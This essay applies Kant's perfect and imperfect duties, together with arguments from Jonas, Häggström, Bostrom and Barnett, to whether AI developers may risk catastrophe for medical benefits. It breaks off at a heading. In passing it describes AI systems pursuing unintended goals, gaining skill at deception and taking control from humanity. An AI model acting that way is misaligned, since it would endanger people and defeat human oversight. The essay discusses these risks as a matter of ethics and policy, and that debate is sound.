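# Risking Catastrophe for AI's Benefits: Perfect and Imperfect Duties in Kantian Ethics

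## Two kinds of duty and the choice about AI

The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant divided moral duties into two kinds. A perfect, or strict, duty requires or forbids a specific kind of act, regardless of what the agent wants. Examples are the duties to keep promises and not to defraud people. An imperfect, or wide, duty requires adopting an end, such as the happiness of others, but leaves open how and how far to pursue it.

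Several companies are trying to build AI far more capable than any human expert, and some of their own researchers think the result could kill everyone. The companies defend this by pointing to the good such AI might do, above all curing disease and creating material abundance. In Kant's terms, risking lives for these benefits looks like breaking a perfect duty to fulfil an imperfect one. Kant has a reputation for forbidding that, and the reputation is roughly deserved. But this may not settle the case of AI, because it is not obvious that endangering people breaks a perfect duty, or that helping them is always an imperfect one.

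### Kant's four examples

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant looked for a single principle behind all duties. He concluded that you may act only on a maxim that you could also will as a law for everyone. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, roughly of the form "in circumstances C, I will do A to bring about E".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* describes the test in steps. You state your maxim, then imagine a world in which everyone acts on it, as if by a law of nature. You then ask whether you can conceive of your maxim in that world and, if you can, whether you could rationally will to act on it there. If you cannot conceive of the maxim as a universal law, you have a perfect duty never to act on it. If you can conceive of it but cannot rationally will it, the duty is imperfect.

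The false promise is the clearest case of the inconceivable sort. A man short of money considers borrowing some with a promise to repay it that he knows he won't keep. Now suppose that everyone in need did the same by a law of nature. Nobody would believe such promises any more. But the man's plan needs a lender who believes him, so he is trying to imagine a world in which such promises both work and cannot exist. Kant objects to this contradiction, not to the unpleasantness of a world without trust. The contradiction would remain however much good the man meant to do with the money.

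Suicide is Kant's example of a breach of perfect duty to oneself. He imagines someone worn down by misfortune whose principle, adopted out of self-love, is to shorten his life once it threatens more pain than pleasure. Kant argues that self-love exists to keep people alive, so a system of nature that used the same feeling to destroy life would contradict itself. This argument is weaker than the one about promises because it depends on feelings having natural purposes.

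The other two examples pass the first test and fail the second. In one, a prosperous man sees others struggling and decides neither to help them nor to take anything from them. Kant concedes that the human race could get on well if everyone lived this way, even better than in a world where people talk about benevolence but cheat one another. But the man cannot will such a world, because he may one day need help himself, and his own law would leave him no hope of getting it.

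Kant describes a well-off man who prefers amusement to developing his talent. Kant says the man can conceive of a world where everyone lives this way but, as a rational being, must will the development of all his faculties. As stated, this argument is not very convincing, because nobody has time to develop every talent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a way to fix it. Everyone wills their own happiness, and nobody can make much progress toward it unless they and other people develop at least some abilities, so nobody can rationally will a world in which no one ever does.

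The two kinds of duty therefore differ in form. In the philosopher Thomas Hill's formula, which the encyclopedia uses, perfect duties come with "never" or "always" attached, while imperfect duties require at least that one act "sometimes and to some extent".

### The Formula of Humanity and the word "merely"

Kant then applied a second principle, the Formula of Humanity, to the same four cases. This principle matters more than the first for the AI question. It requires everyone to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and "never merely as means". By humanity Kant meant the rational nature that lets people set and pursue their own ends.

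The word "merely" matters because a ban on using people at all would rule out much of ordinary life. Someone who pays a plumber to mend a pipe is using the plumber, but this isn't wrong, because the plumber has agreed to the job and wants the fee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives similar cases: waiters use customers to get tips, customers use waiters to get food, and professors try out their ideas on students.

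The lying borrower's lender, by contrast, cannot agree to what is happening, because the scheme works only while the lender misunderstands it. Kant thought this was even clearer in attacks on people's freedom or property. Philosophers still disagree about what turns using people into merely using them, and about whether someone who only endangers bystanders is using them at all.

For Kantians, the ban holds even when breaking it would do more good overall. The standard example is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by taking the organs of one unwilling person. Kant would forbid this because, as he also argues in the *Groundwork*, anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but a person has dignity, which has no equivalent. On that view, nobody is entitled to weigh the five lives against the one.

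The formula also requires treating people as ends, which takes more than leaving them alone. The man who helps nobody doesn't use anyone, but Kant objects that his respect for others is purely negative, when he should also make their ends his own as far as possible. In Kant's system, humanity is therefore both a limit on what anyone may do and something to further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces perfect duties to the first role and some of Kant's arguments for imperfect duties to the second.

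### Latitude, and what others may enforce

Beneficence is the imperfect duty to make other people's happiness one of one's own ends and to act on it, not just wish them well. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, an English version of his introduction to the second half of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant leaves it to other people to decide what counts as their happiness, though he allows a helper to decline requests that they have no right to make.

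Kant argues that a law prescribing a maxim rather than a particular action cannot specify exactly how one should act or how much one should do (6:390). The room this leaves is called latitude. It allows a person to limit one maxim of duty by another, as when love of one's parents limits what one does for one's neighbours in general, but Kant denies that it permits exceptions to the maxim. Looking after one's father is therefore a good reason for not helping a stranger, and a better one than not feeling like it, at least in this passage.

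A few pages later Kant seems less strict. He says that I must give up part of my welfare for others without hope of return, but that nobody can say exactly how large a part, and that a rule requiring everyone to sacrifice their own true needs to the happiness of others would defeat itself. The encyclopedia entry *Perfect duties* notes that scholars still argue about whether imperfect duties make room for a person's own inclinations. But all readings leave some choice of means, so a duty to help the sick does not by itself require us to use advanced AI to help them.

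Kant also assigned merit and blame differently for the two kinds of duty. Fulfilling an imperfect duty earns merit, which he wrote as +a. Failing to do so on some occasion usually counts as 0, a lack of merit, and becomes a vice (−a) only when someone makes it a principle never to help. Breaking a perfect duty is culpable every time. Hope (2022), in *Perfect and Imperfect Duty*, separates three ideas that Kant combined: the contrast between the two tests, whether people may occasionally leave a duty unfulfilled, and that some duties can be fulfilled to a greater or lesser degree. Hope thinks the ideas ultimately belong together, but it is still useful to distinguish them because "beneficence is imperfect" is easily mistaken for "beneficence is optional", and only the second idea gives that reading any support.

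Kant also divides duties into duties of right and duties of virtue. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he defines duties of right as those that an external lawgiver can impose, and duties of virtue as those that no external lawgiver can. Other people can force me to hand over money, but they cannot force me to make someone's happiness my own end, because I have to adopt an end for myself. The distinction has little to do with how important the duties are.

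Coercion needs its own justification, which Kant bases on freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. The state may block an action that would take away another person's rightful freedom, and in doing so it is "hindering a hindrance to freedom".

The two divisions do not match exactly. Kant counts the duty not to kill oneself as perfect, but others may not enforce it. A duty can also be enforceable in principle but not in practice. Kant says that a shipwrecked passenger has no right to seize another passenger's plank, even though no punishment could deter someone who is about to drown.

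For AI, the division affects when force is permissible. Governments may forcibly stop a company from building dangerous AI if building it violates the rights of the people it endangers. But if a company that declines to build it only falls short in beneficence, nobody may force the company to build it on that ground, however many people would gain.

### The choice

Catastrophic risk here means the chance that advanced AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes control from it. The main concern is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual task. No system has reached that level, but the prospect is no longer remote, since current systems write software, carry out long tasks with little supervision and solve well-known open problems in mathematics. A catastrophe might begin with a person who uses AI to make weapons, or with a system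 that pursues goals nobody intended.

Experts were saying this publicly by 2023, when many of them signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In 2026 the warnings became more specific, and more of them came from inside the companies. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading developers, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tone this down for the press. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher estimated the chance at more than 10% over the next ten years. Chivers's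 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Some of those in charge appear to agree, at least in part. *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that several executives have endorsed slowing development for safety reasons. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

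*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic recent attempt to measure the risk. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 on 24 kinds of AI risk, over three rounds in which they could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5%. With sensible, affordable precautions, that average fell to 12%, but no risk on the list fell below 5%.

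Those figures are alarming, but they are not estimates of catastrophic risk as defined above. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a bad enough financial crash would qualify. Forecasting tournaments that set a much higher threshold, around 800 million deaths, have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecast of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. So informed people disagree by a factor of ten or more, and nobody has a method that would settle the disagreement. Still, no regulator would license a power station with a 3% chance of causing human extinction.

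The same experts judged that users and the general public are the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI have the main responsibility for addressing those risks. Most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no part in deciding whether to risk one.

One remaining question is whether anyone may impose this risk on everyone else for the sake of the benefits. Another is whether stopping wrongs the people who would have benefited. Answering "no" to the first does not settle the second. Suppose a woman dies of a disease that AI would have cured. She may have died because of the halt without being wronged by it, just as the surgeon who refuses to cut up a stranger does not wrong the five patients who die. But if she had a claim to the cure, stopping might wrong her even though going ahead would have wronged others, in which case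 both choices would wrong someone.

People who take both questions seriously tend towards one of three positions. The strictest is that no benefit can justify exposing humanity to this risk, so the builders must stop. The opposite position is that the benefits are urgent and every delay means more deaths, so the builders should continue. The third is that the builders may take some risk, but only after meeting certain conditions.

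## The view that no benefit can justify the risk

Someone who holds the strictest position need not believe that AI will probably kill everyone, or that its benefits are imaginary. They can grant the companies' most hopeful forecast, in which AI cures cancer and ends poverty, and still say that the companies must stop. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Imposing a catastrophic risk on people who have not agreed to it breaches a perfect duty.
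2. Delivering cures and abundance is at most an imperfect duty.
3. An imperfect duty never licenses anyone to breach a perfect one.
4. So the cures and the abundance cannot justify imposing the risk.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and none of them depends on how many cures there would be or exactly how likely a catastrophe is. So to answer the argument, a company has to deny a premise rather than promise more cures.

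The claim about imposing risk rests mainly on the Formula of Humanity. Unlike the lender deceived by a false promise, many of the people AI endangers know about the danger, but nobody has asked them to accept it and they cannot opt out. *The Ethics of Building What We Cannot Control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the formula directly to superintelligence and warns that people alive today may become "instruments in the machinery of progress". It argues that even a 1% risk would be intolerable, since no one would let a child experiment with a device that had a 1% chance of killing.

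That comparison doesn't show that the developers are using anyone, though it does make the risk look outrageous. The borrower's plan depends on the lender's trust, whereas a company could build superintelligence just as well if everyone else were out of danger. To defend this premise, a Kantian has to argue that disregarding people's lives either treats them merely as means or violates their rights. The essay's conclusion is also milder than the strict position. Its author asks under what conditions anyone may attempt superintelligence, and puts the burden of proof on those who assume that humanity will survive it.

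The claim about cures relies on the latitude people have in how they fulfill the duty of beneficence, since a company's owners could help the sick by paying for ordinary medical research instead. The words "at most" allow for the stronger view that nobody has a duty to speed up medicine at all.

Most people already accept the last premise in everyday cases. An accountant must not embezzle money to give to a hospital, even if the hospital would spend it better than the employer. Salam (2014), in *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations*, calls this premise the priority claim and treats it as Kant's method for resolving moral conflicts, but concludes that nothing in Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties supports it.

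### Kant's condemned criminal

Kant considered a proposal to trade justice for medical knowledge (6:332). The passage appears in *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, William Hastie's 1887 translation of the first half of *The Metaphysics of Morals*. Some physicians want to try dangerous experiments on a criminal condemned to death, from which they might learn something of value to the whole community. They suggest sparing him the death penalty if he agrees to the experiments and survives them. Kant says that a court would reject this with scorn, because justice stops being justice once anyone can trade it for something else, however valuable.

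Just before this, Kant attacks people who search for some advantage that would justify letting a criminal off. Hastie's translation describes them as searching through "Utilitarianism", but Kant's word, in the German text printed in *Kant on the Price of Justice Foregone* (Harper's, 2007), is *Glückseligkeitslehre*, the theory of happiness. Kant connects them with a saying he attributes to the Pharisees, that one man's death is better than the ruin of a whole people. He replies that if justice perishes, human life on earth no longer has any value.

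The physicians offer roughly what the AI companies offer, better medicine for everyone in return for an exception to a strict requirement. Kant doesn't ask how many patients the experiments would save, and a better forecast of the benefits would not have changed his answer.

The most obvious difference is that the criminal agrees to the risk. He also gains a chance of survival he would not otherwise have, and the experiments endanger nobody else. Most people exposed to the risk from AI have not agreed to it, and those who are not already dying could expect to live for years without AI. Since Kant rejects the trade even when the person at risk consents, it might seem that he must reject the AI gamble even more strongly.

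This inference is too quick, because Kant's complaint in the passage is that the criminal would escape the punishment he deserves. The criminal's agreement doesn't make the deal acceptable, since the punishment is not his to bargain over. The case is about what a court owes to justice, which is quite different from what a company owes to bystanders. A reader who doesn't share Kant's belief in the death penalty may see nothing wrong with the physicians' offer except the pressure it puts on a prisoner. Still, Kant says in the same paragraph that nobody should deal with a person merely as a means to someone else's purpose, and he evidently thought that medical progress was no excuse for doing so.

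Kant is more flexible a few pages later. He imagines a murder with so many accomplices that executing them all would soon leave the state without subjects. In this "case of Necessity", he lets the sovereign act as judge and impose a lesser penalty, such as deportation, because the state might otherwise dissolve and its people return to a condition with no public justice. Kant would therefore reduce many sentences to preserve a state, even though he would not reduce one to gain medical knowledge.

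### Jonas on medical progress

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) put much more weight on this difference between gaining something good and preventing ruin. He first applied it to medicine, in his 1969 essay "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects". According to Humanum Review's *Treating the Body as a Thing*, Jonas started from a ban on experimenting on people and thought that any exception needed a justification. He believed that most scientists and physicians had this the wrong way round.

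Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, summarised the rest of Jonas's essay at the council's *Sixth Meeting* (2002). Jonas thought the main wrong in experimenting on a person was turning them into a thing. He did not think it was using them as a means, since that happens everywhere in social life. A conscripted soldier is a means and takes orders, but he still acts, while an experimental subject is a passive sample for others to act on.

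Jonas then considered what could justify this, and did not think the value of health to the public was important enough. He distinguished averting a disaster from promoting a good, and placed medical research between the two but closer to promoting a good. In Kass's summary, medical progress is "societally gratuitous, however noble". A society can carry on even if it cures its diseases slowly. Jonas wrote in the essay that our descendants have a right to an unplundered planet but not to new miracle cures.

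Janet Rowley, a cancer researcher on the council, objected that this leaves out the patients. Cancer patients who have tried every standard treatment often press hardest for something new, and she pointed out that the successes in treating childhood leukaemia depended on such patients. Alfonso Gómez-Lobo, a philosopher on the council, replied that Jonas allows for this, because he does not consider it experimentation to try a new therapy on a patient after the usual ones have failed.

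The reply successfully defends the essay's rule about experiments, but Rowley still has a point about the word "gratuitous", because progress that a society can do without may be the only hope for some of its members. However, her patients accept danger to themselves, and a leukaemia trial does not put their neighbours at risk. Her objection therefore counts against the claim that helping the sick is optional, but not against the claim that nobody may endanger others without their agreement.

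Jonas also had doubts about consent. Patients depend on their doctors and want to please them, so he called even the request for volunteers a kind of semi-conscription. He wanted scientists to recruit themselves first, because they understand the experiment best and share its purpose. AI developers would make excellent subjects by that standard, since they know more about the danger than most people and many believe deeply in the goal. If they could confine the danger to themselves, the essay would give little reason to stop them.

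### Staking humanity's existence

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), Jonas turned from individual patients to humanity as a whole. Acting on a large scale almost always means gambling with other people's interests, so in part of the second chapter he asked how much of what belongs to others anyone may stake.

Jonas answered that a leader may sometimes stake everything others have, as when a government goes to war to save its country from destruction. But this is permissible only to avert the worst evil, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the worst evil. He thought that the great gambles of technology fail this test because their purpose is improvement.

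His rule is stricter when the risk is to humanity as a whole. *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes him as forbidding anyone ever to gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole". He argued that modern technology has increased our power to change the world faster than our power to foresee the results. He concluded that we should make ourselves imagine the bad outcomes vividly and give them more weight than the good ones.

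This rule is most sensibly read as allowing humanity to run a risk of extinction to escape a greater one, but not to live better. Taken literally, it has no exceptions, even for preventing the worst evil, so nobody could obey it if every available option carried some danger of extinction.

If the worst evil means the worst thing that can happen to a person, death from disease is surely among the worst. Disease kills tens of millions of people a year, and for each of them death is a complete loss. Someone with a terminal illness who hears that a cure would be a mere "improvement" could fairly ask what would count as an evil.

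Jonas, however, meant an evil that a whole people cannot survive or endure. A plague that threatened to kill everyone would qualify, and so might one that destroyed a country. Cancer and heart disease, terrible as they are, would not, because humanity has always lived with disease and has raised children and built cities in spite of it. The distinction is at least principled, since people who die of disease leave others behind and an extinction would leave no one. Whether it deserves so much weight depends on whether humanity's survival matters beyond the lives of the people in it.

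Jonas thought it did, but not for Kant's reasons. He found Kant's reverence for the moral law too formal to move anyone, and based responsibility on the purposes in living nature and on the care that parents owe to children. *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas, judges his argument that humanity ought to exist untenable, though partly repairable. This is a bigger problem for Jonas's theory than for the case against AI, because a catastrophe would kill people who are alive now, and they can object without proving that humanity ought to exist.

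### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues for a similar conclusion without relying on Kant or Jonas. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks, "Shall we try and jump it?" The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

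Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the company's model GPT-5. He notes three differences:

- The passenger knows the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe.
- The stakes are far larger with AI. The model might do much more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives are at risk instead of four.
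- The driver asks his passengers for permission. Altman has asked few people or none.

In Häggström's view, all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. This is clearest for permission. It is less clear for the stakes, because much of the example's force comes from how little five minutes matters. If one of the passengers were bleeding to death and the hospital were on the other side, the family might reasonably choose to jump. But the driver would still be wrong to jump without asking them, and the strict position depends on this part of the example.

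OpenAI released GPT-5 soon after Häggström wrote, and the world survived. That is little evidence that the risk was justified, since a driver who makes it across a gap was still reckless to try. Häggström gives an older example from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that testing the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and judged this very unlikely, though they still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The test went ahead in July 1945, when the people in charge did not yet know that the atmosphere could not catch fire.

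Häggström would accept a 10⁻³⁰ risk of global disaster, because crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a chain of events that ends in one. He is less comfortable with a risk of one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he won't declare such a risk forbidden on that calculation alone, since philosophers still disagree about calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He puts the current risk at more than 10%.

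Anyone who defends the numbered argument must make a similar concession. If imposing any chance of catastrophe breached a perfect duty, crossing the street would be wrong. So the first premise can apply only above some level of risk, and forecasts still matter, at least for deciding whether AI exceeds that level. The experts' estimates differ widely, but most are far above 10⁻³⁰.

Setting the acceptable level of risk for each product separately would not work, because the risks would add up. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said in 2023 that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. If every new model carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

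Aaronson's reason for accepting a 2% risk is also awkward for the strict position. He hopes AI will save humanity from other threats to its survival. His goal is to avert the worst evil, so neither Jonas's ban on gambling for improvement nor the premise about cures and abundance addresses his reason. Some developers make a related argument that if they stop, someone less careful will build superintelligence first.

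Häggström gives some reason to be suspicious of that second appeal. DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI then distrusted OpenAI. Each new company was meant to make the race safer but also added another competitor. A builder who cites the danger of the race has to subtract the danger created by its own decision to compete. The hope that AI will rescue us from pandemics or nuclear war is harder to dismiss, but it needs evidence that AI would remove more danger than it adds.

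Lack of consent remains the plainest objection to what the companies are doing, though it is hard to say whose consent they would need. In medicine each patient can refuse, but giving everyone on Earth a veto would block almost any large project. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He adds that the companies would need this consent even if no catastrophe followed, because they expect to transform work and much of the rest of society. When he wrote, he saw no elections or electorate that met these conditions.

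A majority vote would not satisfy the numbered argument as it stands, because those who voted against would not have agreed. Kant used a different test for public decisions: whether a whole people could agree to them. He applied it to hereditary nobility, arguing that no one can be supposed to throw away their own freedom, so a whole people could not agree to be born under the command of others. A sovereign, he concluded, may not impose on a people what they could not decide for themselves.

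A people could perhaps agree to risk its existence for better medicine. Voters have elected governments that promised dangerous wars, and a population with many sick people might accept some danger for a cure. But it could accept the danger only for itself, and a catastrophe caused by superintelligence would also kill people in countries that had no vote.

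## The view that the benefits are urgent and delay costs lives

People in countries with no say over AI also have no say over whether they age or get ill. About 170,000 people die every day, and supporters of continued AI development think AI could prevent many future deaths. In their view, stopping also risks other people's lives.

### What the developers promise

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years of its arrival. He used "powerful AI" to mean something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would plan experiments and direct laboratory work as well as analyse data.

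Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, about one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make them, and often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He infers that with much more talent, such discoveries would come at least ten times as fast. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells take time to grow and animal experiments can last months. He is less worried about clinical trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

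Amodei also thinks that human lifespans could double to 150 years. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes his reasoning that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century and could do so again. This argument is weak because, as he acknowledges, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing children's deaths, and slowing ageing is a different problem. He says that any of his predictions could "very easily be wrong".

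He repeated these hopes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), but devoted that essay to the risks. By September he wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which he says matters to him because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He says that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast is reckless.

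In the sequel *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build it. Häggström, the mathematician who compared AI developers to a reckless taxi driver, thinks Amodei has barely slowed down. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

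### Bostrom's surgery comparison

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is better known for warning about AI, makes a more careful argument for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who will die within months without surgery but might die on the operating table. He objects to the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone playing Russian roulette would be fine if they put the gun down. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

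He takes a person-affecting view, which in his paper means counting only the interests of people alive today. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes the average person has about 40 years left if it is never launched. If it is launched, medicine might keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

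Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Life expectancy after launch is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

More generally, let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

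x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, with no improvement in quality, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. So the 97% figure depends on success giving people enormously long lives, and on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. In some of his later models, Bostrom discounts future years by 3% a year. Applying that discount to the simple choice between now and never cuts the limit from 97% to 44%.

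| Assumption about life after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 1,400 years, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 60 years, each twice as good as a year now | 67% |

All of these limits are far above most published estimates of extinction risk. Saeri and colleagues, for example, cite a forecast of roughly 3% this century. On Bostrom's simple measure, developing superintelligence would be worth a 3% risk of killing everyone if it gave each survivor about 15 more months of life.

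### How long to wait

A patient who needs surgery might still wait for a better surgeon. Similarly, delaying superintelligence gives researchers time to make it safer, but people who would have benefited die in the meantime. Bostrom looks for the point at which waiting another year would do more harm than good. If safety research reduces the risk at a continuous rate r, his equation for the best delay implies launching once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch.

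Suppose that launching today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a best delay of about nine years, and the risk at launch is still 19%. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about four years. If it removes only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, at 50% risk. Bostrom finds that long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace.

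These numbers probably exaggerate the harm of a short delay. Bostrom gets an average of 40 remaining years by assuming that one person in 40 dies every year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. The two differ because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the real death rate, and research removing a tenth of the risk each year, waiting another year would be worthwhile today if the risk was above about 6%. That threshold would rise as today's population aged, but today it is much lower than 19%.

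Bostrom then adds that people value extra years less when they already expect many, which is why few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. This makes longer delays worthwhile, but not dramatically longer. He also argues that safety research may speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can study the system itself. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers build the system quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before releasing it widely.

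He acknowledges that the paper leaves out people who do not yet exist. He also says that nobody controls the timing of superintelligence, and that attempts to pause could backfire by driving the work into secret programmes or by becoming permanent. In his view, a breakthrough against ageing that didn't need superintelligence could justify waiting much longer, perhaps 50 years. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

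He also treats death as the worst outcome in his calculations. But AI could take control from humanity and leave people alive. Some of those futures could be worse than dying at 80, yet they would count as successes if measured by years lived.

### What the average hides

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of disaster can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. Critics of the paper noticed that, under the simple model, launching would then be better than not launching even if it was certain to kill 97% of people (nearly eight billion), as long as the other 3% (about 240 million) would live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is two years more than without the launch.

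It also gives this plan the same score as a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of saving everyone. Anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the gamble is worse, since the plan's 240 million survivors could have children. The critics concluded that if killing 97% of humanity is monstrous, the gamble must be too.

Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that launching can raise life expectancy, and that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The later models exist because the simple one leaves so much out. His reply is fair about the 97%, but the later models can also favour launching at high risk. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best launch date in his basic timing model is when the risk has fallen only to 32%.

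He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the statistics are the same. He added that some people object to very unequal outcomes, which the plan would produce even if everyone had the same chance of surviving.

Most Kantians would agree with the first of these points, but that point limits what Bostrom's argument can show. If it matters how people die, as well as how many years they lose, then a gain in life expectancy cannot settle whether a company may impose the risk. A person who dies of heart disease and someone who dies because a company took a gamble may lose the same number of years, but only the second has a complaint against the company.

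### Barnett on people alive now

Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for another paper. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who wants faster development, thinks those interests should not decide the matter. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) bases his case on what AI could do for the billions of people alive today, mainly through better medicine and greater prosperity.

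The argument he rejects comes from Bostrom's own earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which argued that the future could contain an enormous number of people if humanity survives and settles space. Barnett puts Bostrom's estimate at more than 10²³ lives. On this argument, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than saving everyone alive today.

Barnett first objects that nobody can predict a policy's effects over such a long time. Experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do in 20 years, so claims about the next billion years deserve little weight. That seems right about most policies, but extinction is an exception. If humanity dies out this century, we can be confident there will be no humans in the next one.

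His other, more original objection is that AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and could build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might also end the chance of intelligent life from Earth ever spreading through space. Barnett therefore regards human extinction from AI as a catastrophe for the eight billion people it would kill, but not on the astronomical scale that Bostrom described. Some people reply that the machines might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation would contain nobody who could benefit. Barnett thinks they have no good reason to assume that only biological brains can produce anything of moral value.

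Setting aside the far future leaves a comparison between the lives AI might take and the lives it might save. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point. He is right about both in terms of expected deaths, since one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, and about 62 million people die each year at current rates. (Barnett says that nearly a billion people would die during a ten-year delay, but Bostrom's daily figure gives about 620 million.) If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would save lives overall only if it cut the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

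Barnett thinks the risk of extinction from AI is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it, because people usually make technologies safer by using them. Engineers learned from accidents with planes and lifts, and doctors learned from mistakes with anaesthesia. This is a good argument about AI failures that people can recover from, but after an accident that kills everyone, nobody would be left to correct the design. Barnett has acknowledged that his case depends largely on the risk being low.

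Even if Barnett is right about future generations, he has not answered the strict position, which rests on the complaint by people alive now that nobody asked them before endangering them. He does speak of wrongs as well as numbers when he says that a government which forcibly blocks a cure harms the patients who die without it. But his general case, like Bostrom's paper, is mostly about outcomes, and a Kantian defence of the builders needs more than that.

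### A Kantian version

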